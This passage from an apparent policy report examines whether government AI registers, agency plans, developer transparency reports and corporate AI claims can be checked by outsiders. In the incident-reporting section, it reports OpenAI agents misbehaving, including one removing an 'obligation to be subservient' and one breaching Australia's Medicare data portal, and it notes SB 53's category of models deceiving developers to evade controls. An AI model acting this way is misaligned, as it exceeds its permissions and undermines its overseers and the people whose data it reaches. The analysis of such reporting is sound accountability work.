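| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, US) |
| Appeals | 1 (US) |

The last row is wrong, or at least out of date. The British form also has questions about appeals and risks, and DWP answered both in its December 2025 record. It wrote that claimants can appeal a decision about an advance in the usual way, with no separate process for the model. That is more helpful than ICE's unexplained refusal of appeals for the Hurricane Score. The general pattern is still convincing, since the great majority of registers have no questions on either topic.

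The US form covers the most topics, 21 of the 23, but agencies answered only 54.9% of its questions on average, the lowest rate of any register in the study. Some of the blanks may be legitimate, since OMB does not require every answer for every use. Argentina and Singapore reached 100%, but their forms cover only five and eight topics. A government could raise its response rate by deleting the questions that agencies find hardest to answer.

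The British register scored at least 99.6% for completeness, but a field containing "Withheld under FOI Act" counts as filled in, so a record can look complete while giving the reader very little information.

The British mandate greatly increased the number of records once it had clear rules and a deadline, and it probably led departments to disclose some tools they would have preferred not to discuss. There is much less reason to think it changed how departments use those tools. The most promising example is DWP's decision to retrain its fraud model, but the department announced that decision five months before it published the model's record.

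## What do agency AI plans and transparency statements tell outsiders?

American compliance plans and AI strategies, like Australian transparency statements, describe a whole agency's intentions and procedures, whereas registers in Britain, the Netherlands and Canada at least name individual tools. Outsiders can use a contract to check what an inventory says about a tool's vendor or start date, but they have almost no way to disprove an agency's claim that it is committed to using AI responsibly.

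### American compliance plans

OMB's March 2024 memorandum gave agencies 180 days to publish either a compliance plan or a written determination that they did not use, and did not expect to use, the kinds of AI it covered. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, looked for these documents at 266 federal agencies and bureaus. By October 20, 2024, they had found 42 plans and 13 determinations. Most of the others were bureaus that relied on a parent department's plan. All 24 major departments and agencies had published a plan, though five were late. Compliance was much better than under an earlier AI order, when only 5 of 40 agencies published the plans they owed.

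Wang and colleagues also scored the contents of the 42 plans. OMB had given agencies a template, which the researchers reconstructed from instructions that agencies had pasted into their plans. They divided the template into 58 questions and marked each plan yes, partial or no on every question.

| What the agency did in its plan | Plans, out of 42 |
|---|---:|
| Mentioned an internal AI governance body | 37 |
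| Described how it collects AI uses from the whole agency | 31 |
| Explained how its inventory would be comprehensive | 23 |
| Explained how its inventory would track updates | 21 |
| Reported safeguards for generative AI | 14 |
| Explained how it put those safeguards into practice | 9 |

Agencies were more willing to report that a committee existed than to explain how their processes worked. The most worrying plans are the 19 that did not explain how the agency would make its inventory comprehensive, because an inventory omits whatever the agency fails to find. OMB did not require agencies to address every item in the template, so these omissions broke no rule. Even a good explanation would not have guaranteed a good inventory. The Small Business Administration published its plan but never published its 2024 inventory.

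In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, Tobin-Miyaji (2024) reviewed 31 of the plans for the Electronic Privacy Information Center and was much harsher. She welcomed the wide use of a voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, but found that some agencies had done little more than repeat OMB's requirements. When OMB asked about barriers to responsible AI use, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) replied that it "plans to establish a working group" to identify them. The Energy Department also assigned its safeguards to a working group, without stating the group's criteria or what would happen to a tool that failed.

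The plans also rarely mentioned the tools that might affect the people reading them. VA's plan did not mention an app, listed in its inventory, that tracks veterans' mental health by monitoring how they use their phones. The Social Security Administration's plan left out Insight, a tool that alerts staff to possible problems in disability decisions. In a survey by the agency's inspector general, a fifth of the staff who used Insight reported accuracy issues with its alerts.

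Tobin-Miyaji's examples show that an agency's AI plan is a poor substitute for a list of its tools. But she goes too far in suspecting that the two agencies either did not realize the tools she cites affected people's rights or were hiding it. The template had no question about individual tools, and agencies had until December to publish their new inventories.

The next round of plans and the first AI strategies were due by September 30, 2025. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* counted roughly 20 plans and 14 strategies from 22 agencies. Nine of the major agencies had published neither. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown when reporters asked, but the shutdown began the day after the deadline.

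The Department of Energy described its obstacles to using AI in almost the same words as the year before. This may have been honest, since a shortage of good data can easily last a year, but a reader can't tell whether the problem persisted or the department just copied the old text. The SEC still had no process for waiving safeguards and wrote that it "plans to develop a process."

### Finding and reading the Australian statements

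Australia has required departments and many other agencies to publish AI transparency statements since February 28, 2025. Defense and intelligence agencies, and government bodies that are separate legal entities, can publish voluntarily. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) runs the policy. Under the original version of DTA's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, agencies had to explain why they use AI, sort their uses into broad categories and describe how they monitor them, but they did not have to list individual uses. According to Mallesons' *AI transparency in Government leaderboard*, only 60% of the agencies required to publish met the February deadline.

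*AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026), by a University of Sydney team, tested whether the public could find the statements and learn anything from them. The team began in August 2025 with automated Google searches of government websites. It then searched the individual websites of 198 public bodies, first with software and then by hand.

ADM+S's early results made agencies' AI transparency statements seem harder to find than they were. In October 2025, it reported that only 29 of 224 agencies had easily identifiable statements, but 29 was the number of statements whose text the first version of its software had extracted. A revised search for links returned 110 results. The researchers mostly blame their scraping techniques, which struggled with PDFs and pages that load in stages. Their better evidence that the statements are hard to find is that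 very few agencies had followed DTA's recommendation to link to the statement from their website's main menu.

In November, DTA gave the team its own list of 92 agencies, all of which it apparently considered compliant. One was the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which closed in 2014 and for which the team could find neither a statement nor a website.

Weatherall and colleagues also named 30 bodies that might have a duty to publish a statement but had none they could find. The list is not a count of violations, because it includes the National Disability Insurance Agency, which the government only encouraged to publish, according to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*. The agency was seeking technology to "accurately predict support needs". If it was exempt, the bigger problem is that the mandate leaves out an agency whose AI could affect disabled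 people's support.

The team's final set had 110 statements, including voluntary ones, and one member read them all. Fourteen agencies said they used no AI, and the reader could not tell whether another five used it. Fourteen statements did not address human oversight, and seven of these came from agencies that were using AI.

Nineteen statements repeated or paraphrased a single sentence from DTA's Standard. The Treasury, for example, said it had no AI that people deal with directly, or that has a major effect on them, "without human intervention". This could mean that the public never encounters the Treasury's AI, that the AI has only minor effects on people, or that it has major effects but an official checks the output. The Treasury had done what DTA asked, but DTA had combined several questions into one, so agencies could answer correctly without revealing much.

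In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured what the statements cover. They searched the websites of 174 government bodies in November 2025, found 101 statements, and sorted all 2,923 sentences into ten categories. Every statement mentioned compliance with rules, in about eight passages on average. Only 74% mentioned effects on the public, in fewer than two passages on average. The median statement was 498 words long, and a typical one required college-level reading skills.

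These percentages measure only whether a topic was mentioned. The Treasury's sentence would presumably count as covering effects on the public, although a reader learns almost nothing from it.

DTA has since fixed some of the problems. It opened a central register in March 2026, the month after Weatherall and colleagues recommended one. DTA (2026) announced that all 94 agencies required to publish a statement had done so, along with 20 that volunteered. But DTA says on the register, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, that it "does not validate or endorse individual statements", so full compliance means only that every required agency has published one.

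By November 2026, DTA had also split the confusing question in two, asking separately about direct interaction and significant impact. It did not add the third question the researchers wanted, about decisions made with no human involved. Outside scrutiny probably helped bring about these reporting changes, but nobody has shown that any agency uses AI differently as a result.

### Two sentences compared

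Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, wrote in its statement, "We do not use AI to process claims". The Office of the eSafety Commissioner, which regulates online safety, wrote, "We may employ AI across various corporate and enabling functions".

A reader could test the first sentence: if a contract, an internal manual or an employee revealed that an AI model was sorting claims, Services Australia would have to explain the discrepancy. No evidence could contradict the second sentence, because it is true whether the eSafety office uses AI every day, has never used it or might start next year.

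Pan and colleagues are more critical of denials like the first, which they call "negative assurance". They point out that welfare agencies assure readers that a human makes the decision but generally give no detail on how the review works or how often staff intervene. The criticism is fair, but a flat denial is still far more useful than a statement hedged with "may".

Services Australia's denial also depends on what it counts as AI. The Australian Taxation Office excludes software that follows fixed rules, and Pan and colleagues found the same exclusion across the statements. Robodebt, the government scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients by averaging their incomes, used simple arithmetic. Under that exclusion, an agency could run a similar scheme today and truthfully deny using AI. Readers need to know the agency's definition, but only 41% of the statements gave one.

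### A record of every revision

Agencies update their statements by overwriting the old page. Ben Swift of the Australian National University built a public website that keeps the earlier versions. In *APS AI Tracker*, Swift (2025) describes it as "marking the government's homework". A program visits every statement daily, saves a copy and logs any change in wording. APS AI Tracker's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* reports that the program logged 436 changes across 112 statements between November 11, 2025, and June 2026. Many were trivial. An AI model now summarizes the important ones, and readers can check its summaries against the changed wording.

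The tracker also measures how much of each statement is original. The health department scored 0%, but APS AI Tracker's *About this tracker* explains that the score excludes any text shared with another agency and can't show who copied whom. Several small health bodies use the department's computer systems, and if they also copied its statement, the department could score zero for text it wrote itself.

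Revisions to the statements are more informative than the scores. In April 2026, the education department removed from its statement a commitment that the public would not interact with a chatbot when contacting it, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education*. It also deleted its examples of AI use. The department may have no chatbot, but anyone who read only the new statement would not know about the earlier commitment.

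The information commissioner's office, which had helped the Sydney team, said until October 2026 that it did not use AI. It then disclosed several uses, including summarizing material for regulatory cases, as APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* records. The office published "XXXXX" in place of the date of the update. The tracker provides that date, but not when the office began using AI.

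Some revisions gave outsiders more to check. The Department of Social Services named its AI tools and added a table of the policy's requirements, with due dates up to December 2026, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. Geoscience Australia, the national geology agency, promised in May 2026 to appoint a chief AI officer by July. A revision logged on October 29 named its chief executive to the post, according to APS AI Tracker's *Geoscience Australia*. The agency may have made the appointment before the revision, but the deadline at least gave outsiders a reason to ask whether it had.

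### The case for agency-wide documents

A good defense of these documents is that they give outsiders someone to question. Of the 110 Australian statements, 92 gave details about an accountable official, 7 mentioned one without giving details, and 11 didn't mention one. The US government's AI website no longer lists agencies' chief AI officers, so compliance plans have become a useful way to identify them. FedScoop learned from the 2025 plans who held the job at DHS and the housing department.

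But a named official may have little time for the work. Wang and colleagues found that 71 of 80 American chief AI officers also held another senior post. The information can also be inconsistent, even at DTA. As of May 2026, DTA named its AI branch manager and its chief operating officer as the accountable officials, then assigned some of their duties to the chief technology officer. The revision history in APS AI Tracker's *Digital Transformation Agency* shows that DTA had replaced the chief technology officer in one sentence but forgotten to update the next.

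Supporters can also argue, with some evidence, that writing the document forces an agency to organize itself. Thirteen American agencies that did not have to set up an AI governance body reported doing so anyway, though some gave the job to an existing committee. DHS promised a risk management framework in its 2024 plan and reported in 2025 that it had created one. The Transportation Department identified no specific barriers to using AI in 2024 but described several a year later.

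This is evidence of activity, mostly from the agencies' own accounts. Wang and colleagues did not assess whether any of that activity worked. They concluded from interviews with chief AI officers that short deadlines and a narrow focus on compliance risked "compliance theater". The interviewees were anonymous and not necessarily representative, but they had little reason to criticize their own work.

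Agency-wide documents do suit very small bodies. Australia's Safety, Rehabilitation and Compensation Commission has no staff of its own and relies on Comcare, the federal workers' compensation agency, for its systems, so a separate list of AI systems would add nothing. In its statement, the commission refers readers to Comcare's (SRCC, 2026).

However, this is a weak argument against lists in general, because a small agency that uses little AI can publish a short list, as the US International Trade Commission did. The argument is even weaker for a tax office or a welfare department.

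In Australia, the cost of producing a list of AI uses is also becoming a poor excuse for not publishing one. Under the policy that took effect in December 2025, agencies must compile internal registers of their more consequential AI uses. DTA lets them publish these registers but does not require it, so the public will see only those that agencies choose to release.

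## What do AI developers' responsible-AI reports disclose, and who can check them?

AI developers describe their governance much as agencies do in compliance plans, but at greater length. More organizations are adopting responsible-AI policies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but progress is uneven and slower than the spread of AI. Some of the biggest developers also publish annual responsible-AI reports, and readers have to work out which claims anyone could check.

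### What Microsoft and Google publish

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) is the company's third such report. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) came out in February. Both reports mix counts of what staff did, descriptions of procedures, and results.

| Kind of statement | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Count of activity | Nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews, over 450 reviews of sensitive uses, over 100 red-team operations | Over 350 red-team exercises |
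| Description of process | A rewritten internal standard, incident playbooks on 13 topics | Expert reviews before launch, monitoring afterward |
| Result | "A very small number" of potentially harmful images among more than 2,000 | "Specific gains" in the safety of Gemini 3 |

Microsoft's biggest number is less reliable than it looks because the company describes it in three different ways. In one place Microsoft says it conducted pre-release reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI features or products, in another that it assessed nearly 2,500 releases, and in a third that teams submitted nearly 2,500 cases for expert guidance. These claims aren't equivalent, since a team can submit a case without releasing anything. A reader also can't learn from any of them how often the reviewers stopped or changed a product.

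The red-team numbers have a similar problem. A red team attacks its own company's systems to find weaknesses. One exercise might take an afternoon and another a month, so Google's 350 exercises don't mean it tested its products more thoroughly than Microsoft did.

Some of the process descriptions are easier to check because they concern what a customer sees. Microsoft says that Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that works in a user's email and calendar, needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already approved the action. Google says its browsing agent asks for confirmation before making a purchase. Anyone with access to these products can test these claims, but outsiders can't check Google's launch reviews or Microsoft's quarterly oversight meetings in the same way.

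Both companies report their results vaguely, though the results should be the most useful part. Microsoft writes of Cowork's defenses against manipulation and harmful output, "The results showed a higher degree of resistance across these risk areas". It does not say what the resistance was higher than, or how many attacks succeeded. It is just as vague about its image generator, MAI-Image-2. Reviewers looked at more than 2,000 images by hand, so Microsoft could presumably have published the number of harmful ones.

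Google's equivalent passage says that "Gemini 3 achieved specific gains in reducing sycophancy, resisting prompt injections" and protecting against cyber misuse. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and a prompt injection is a hidden instruction that hijacks a model. The passage gives no figures, but it links to more technical documents, including a model card, which summarizes a model's abilities, limits and test results.

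Even model cards can omit the actual rate of unsafe answers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives automated safety results only as increases or decreases, so readers can't tell whether a rise of two percentage points, for example, would mean going from 1% to 3% or from 40% to 42%.

Google does better by naming outside testers of Gemini 3, including the UK AI Security Institute and the independent evaluator Apollo Research, because a journalist can at least ask them whether they agree with Google's account. Google also published a separate report on how it compared the model with the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

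The most convincing passage in Microsoft's report describes a flaw that outside researchers found in Copilot. Attackers could use Copilot to open files without the access appearing in the audit logs that customers rely on. Microsoft says it searched more than 90 million other security records, found no evidence that anyone had been harmed, and fixed the problem. Customers can test the fix, but they can't check the search or its result because Microsoft held the records. Microsoft also had less choice about disclosing this flaw than it would have had if only its own staff had known about it.

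### A score out of 100

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), an academic study, scored ten developers on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. Developers could earn one point for each of 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the size of the model. The indicators cover how the company built the model, the model itself, and how people use it.

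The researchers have changed how they collect evidence. In 2023 they gathered what companies had already published, scored it, and let the companies rebut the scores before publication. In 2024 they asked companies to write transparency reports for the index, and companies could use these to release information they had not published before.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and scored 13. Seven of the 13 prepared their own reports. The researchers collected the evidence on the other six, partly with AI agents, and checked every item the agents found.

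| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 14 |

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, so the rise between them is fairly meaningful. Much of it came from companies releasing information at the researchers' request. On average, each company released new information on 16.6 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they used to train their main models. This is good evidence that outside pressure can increase disclosure, though some of the new information was only that a company did not use human workers to create training data.

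The fall in 2025 is much harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues conclude that the earlier progress "has deteriorated", but they had rewritten the indicators, often to ask for more specific information, and added questions about how companies monitor models after release and who uses them. They also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which tied with Midjourney for last place. The averages alone don't show how much of the fall reflects greater secrecy rather than harder questions and a different group of companies.

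Individual scores are a better guide, because every company was scored on the same new questions in 2025. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder questions could easily explain the small losses, but they are a poor explanation for Meta's, which halved its score. Mistral was one of the companies that did not prepare a report in 2025, which probably explains part of its loss.

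In a few cases a company clearly stopped disclosing something. AI21 Labs had published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its 2024 model but published no such figures in 2025. The carbon estimate ranged from 2 to 300 tons, so readers lost little when the company stopped publishing it.

The index also gives points for publishing information, whatever that information reveals, and better indicators would not change this. IBM's 95 therefore does not mean that its models are safe or its statements true, and a company that frankly described bad practices could score well. No company in 2025 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. A model that has already seen the test questions can score better than it otherwise would, so even detailed published results are difficult to trust.

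### Promises to the White House and the G7

It is easier to judge whether a company has kept a promise than whether its annual report is adequate, because the report has no obvious standard to meet. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the wording of these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then checked each company against the indicators, using evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

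The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI got 83.3% and Apple 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them, averaging 92.2%. This average is inflated because half of the companies did not make audio or image models and got the points anyway. The eight that did make them still averaged 83.9%, higher than on any other commitment.

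The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores average 17%. Eleven companies got zero, which is unfair to some of them because Meta released the weights of its main models to the public and others hardly developed models at all.

A zero also does not mean that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, so a company could have strong security and never have disclosed it. The study's method can establish only whether companies left public evidence of keeping their commitments, which is a narrower question than the one in its title, whether they kept them. The transparency index, which two of the study's authors also worked on, has the same limitation.

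The commitments' vague wording made them hard to enforce, even in public debate. For example, companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying how. Meta scored the point for this commitment because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Outsiders can catch a broken promise more easily if it names a document, because they don't need an inspector or a leak to see that the document is missing. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite its promises to the White House and at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such information. A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, replied that the company had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". Google faced no penalty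 for releasing the model before the card.

The G7, a group of large wealthy democracies, has gone further by asking companies to report on their promises. Its Hiroshima AI Process produced a code of conduct with 11 commitments in 2023, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for voluntary reports on them. Companies answer a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website. Common questions are an improvement on annual reports because companies can't skip awkward topics as easily and readers can compare answers.

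The companies still provide their own answers. Google's 28-page submission links for support to the company's February 2025 responsible-AI report, which is also Google's account of itself.

It is also unclear who reads these submissions. A government buyer or a researcher could use them, but nobody has to question a company about its answers, and the OECD cannot punish a company for a bad answer. In Bovens's terms, the companies give an account, but no forum has to respond to it.

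Microsoft says it helped a task force develop a second version of the framework, which has simpler reporting and new questions on AI agents. The company describes information sharing as "a stabilizing signal" for regulators, customers and users. Stability is a poor goal for reporting, as public trust is for the British register, because an honest report could reduce it.

### Which model did the company test?

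Model cards and technical safety reports contain more results than the annual reports do, but a result is useful only if it describes the model people are using. Developers can retrain a model after release, rewrite its hidden instructions or adjust its safety filters without changing its name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for ways an outsider could check whether a published test result applies to the model in use.

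A study of nine companies that sell access to their models, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, found that seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, but it reported some of its results on dangerous capabilities as the highest score from several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their questions was the one in the safety report.

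Even a detailed report can be hard to check. OpenAI published a 40-page safety report for GPT-5, with scores for models it called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Software developers who pay for access can choose dated versions, such as the one from August 7, 2025. But OpenAI did not say in the report which dated version had produced the scores, so an auditor who got different results could not tell whether the report was wrong or the model had changed.

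A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten releases over 19 months. These were not silent updates by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because DeepSeek listed them in its public release notes. The study shows that outsiders usually couldn't detect a silent update from a company's documents, but not how often companies make such updates.

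Outsiders could test the models themselves, but the companies' terms of service may get in the way. Cohere, one of the two highest-scoring companies in the study, bans using its service for benchmarking. Five others, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have broader rules against competing uses, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a rule, and press reports mentioned benchmarking as one of the concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't prove that Anthropic would do the same to a university, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against testing.

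Technical limits don't fully explain why AI developers' reports are hard to check. Replicate, which runs other developers' models for customers, gives each version an identifier computed from its contents. Someone who recorded the identifier during a test can later confirm that the model hasn't changed.

Companies can also quietly change the rules they set for themselves. Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. *Silent Revision* (2026) lists nine files that developers replaced without giving them a new version number. Some of the changes were trivial, such as a link that Anthropic added and dashes that OpenAI altered, but a reader could learn this only by comparing the old and new files.

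### Reporting one's own failures

A company has much less reason to disclose that its AI did something alarming than to publish a count of its safety reviews. Incident reports are thus a much harder test of voluntary reporting, which OpenAI has partly passed.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its AI agents had misbehaved, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). OpenAI was also introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). By mid-October it had published 19 cases, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The latest four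 involved financial, medical and government data.

These reports are hard to dismiss as performative compliance because they make embarrassing claims about particular events, and others, such as the owners of the affected systems, may be able to contradict those claims.

Their weakness is that they come late. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the October incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

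So for three months, the government responsible for the data could not investigate the breach or decide whom to warn, and a thorough public account in the autumn does not make up for that delay.

Outsiders also don't know what share of all incidents the 19 represent, because they can't see how many OpenAI investigated and left out, or how many it never noticed. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more misbehavior than one that doesn't, so a low count elsewhere could mean safer agents or less monitoring. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they disclose would mostly penalize those that report honestly.

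California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes some reporting mandatory. As passed, it requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is more than any US agency faces for a bad AI inventory.

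But SB 53 would probably not have required a report on the Medicare breach. The law limits critical safety incidents to a few extreme events:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights
- death or injury because the developer lost control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
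- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A breach with minor direct effects doesn't fit the first three categories in the legal definition. It would fit the last only if the agent had deceived OpenAI and the episode had also revealed a much greater danger. OpenAI's rating scale is separate from the legal definition, so its "critical" rating for two other incidents doesn't determine whether the law covers them.

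The 15-day deadline also has a gap, because it runs from when the developer discovers the incident. A company that takes three months to notice can still report on time. This gives developers a reason not to look hard for incidents, although a company that ignored obvious warnings would be taking a legal risk.

SB 53 also does little to inform the public directly. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state's annual summaries, due from 2027, will be anonymized. OpenAI's voluntary reports told the public about events that the law might have left out. But under the law, companies must keep reporting serious incidents even when the publicity becomes inconvenient, whereas OpenAI could end its voluntary program at any time.

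If OpenAI's later reports keep giving the dates of incidents and of their discovery, outsiders can test its new internal process by measuring whether the delay between the two gets shorter.

### Are the reasons for secrecy any good?

Security is the best reason for a company to withhold information. A full description of how it protects its model weights could help someone steal them, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But Anthropic disclosed that it has a program to detect insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft both described a secure research environment and controls on who can enter it. A thief would learn almost nothing from these statements, so other companies that keep their weights private could safely publish as much.

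Claims of trade secrecy are harder for outsiders to judge, because only the company knows what a competitor would gain from the information. In 2025, IBM disclosed six things that no other company in the index did, so publishing them is possible. But OpenAI might lose more by doing so, since IBM mostly sells to businesses that want reassurance and is not competing to build the most capable model.

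Anthropic is a fairer comparison because it competes directly with OpenAI. Wan and colleagues found that it disclosed more than OpenAI did. The only things OpenAI disclosed that Anthropic didn't were its rewards for outsiders who find flaws and its policy on keeping users' data. If Anthropic can publish information and remain competitive, OpenAI needs a better explanation than competition for withholding the same information.

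Training data is one of the topics on which companies disclose least, probably in large part because of legal risk. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and any company that lists the books and websites it used may give future plaintiffs evidence. Secrecy is rational for the company, but legal risk is a bad reason for the public to accept, because the secrecy protects the company from people who may have a claim against it.

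Governments have started to overrule some of these objections. California now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the EU has similar rules for general-purpose models. Microsoft published summaries for two of its models before the California law took effect, so at least that much information was apparently safe to release.

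## Can claims about companies' own use of AI be checked?

Managers have a reason to exaggerate their company's use of AI to investors, who may pay more for a business that seems ahead of its rivals. They also have a reason to say little about uses that could lead a rejected applicant to sue over a biased hiring tool or employees to resist automation. These claims are harder to check than AI developers' reports, because outsiders can try a developer's products but can't see an insurer's resume screener at work.

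### What companies tell investors

The SEC, which regulates US investment firms and listed companies, has brought several cases over false claims about AI, often called "AI washing". In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, after finding that both had told clients they were using AI in ways that they were not. Delphia had claimed to use collective data to train an AI to predict which companies were about to take off. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Kramer Levin's *SEC Takes Action Against AI Washing*.

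Clients could hardly have discovered this for themselves. They see their returns, and a bad year looks much the same whether a model or a person picked the stocks. The SEC can demand an adviser's records, so it can compare the advertising with what the firm built.

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, which takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In August 2023, the company said the product "consistently takes over 95% of the orders without any human intervention". By November, it was disclosing in its securities filings that 70% of orders needed a person's help, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*.

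The figures are so far apart because Presto defined human intervention narrowly. According to the SEC's order, the high rate it reported for its own technology meant only that restaurant staff had not stepped in. Workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, processed the vast majority of those orders. A restaurant manager watching the product could easily have believed Presto, since nobody in the building was taking the orders.

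Other Presto Voice units had more capable AI, but it belonged to a supplier. Presto's filings from 2021 to 2023 described the technology as if it were its own, according to Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025). The SEC (2025) announced a settlement in January 2025, four months after Presto left Nasdaq. The SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but did not fine it, citing the company's poor finances and its cooperation.

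These penalties are small, but the cases show that a regulator with access to a company's records can prove a claim about AI use false. They don't show how common false claims are, because the SEC chooses which companies to pursue. Specific claims are also much easier to disprove than vague ones. Presto gave a percentage, which investigators could compare with how the company handled orders. A company that calls itself "AI-driven" has said almost nothing that can be checked, so the threat of enforcement may encourage vague claims as well as honest ones.

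### Checking without a subpoena

Outsiders who can't demand a company's records can look for other signs that it uses AI, such as patents or job advertisements for machine learning engineers. These signs are more useful for checking whether a company builds AI than whether it uses AI. An insurer that buys a claims-processing model from a vendor could truthfully say that AI processes its claims, even if it has no AI patents and hires no machine learning engineers.

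A lack of relevant patents might have cast doubt on Presto's claim to have developed the technology, but not on its claim that AI was taking the orders. Job advertisements for order takers in the Philippines, if Presto published any, would have been much more revealing. A mismatch between a company's statements and its hiring is a good reason to ask questions, but seldom proof of a false claim.

The US Census Bureau avoids part of the problem by asking businesses directly about their AI use in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Federal law keeps each firm's answers confidential, so a company can't use them to impress investors and has less reason to leave out uses it wants to hide from its workers. The survey should therefore be a better guide to how many businesses use AI than a count of annual reports that mention it.

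However, confidentiality also prevents anyone from checking a particular company's claims against what it told the Census Bureau. The national average isn't a fair standard for a large listed company either, because most American businesses are small. The person who fills in the survey, like the officials who compiled some of the federal inventories, may not know which tools colleagues use.

### New York City's hiring law

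Companies have much less reason to boast about the software that rejects job applicants, but New York City's Local Law 144 makes them publish information about it. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that scores resumes or ranks candidates for promotion. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates.

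The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race or ethnicity, or how highly it scores them. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group to get its "impact ratio". For example, if a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold that US regulators and courts use as a rule of thumb to spot possible discrimination.

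But Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others. The city hoped that publicity would let applicants avoid biased tools and push employers to choose fairer ones.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how much an applicant could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

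| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that the researchers believed met the law. The sample leaned toward employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent privately to applicants.

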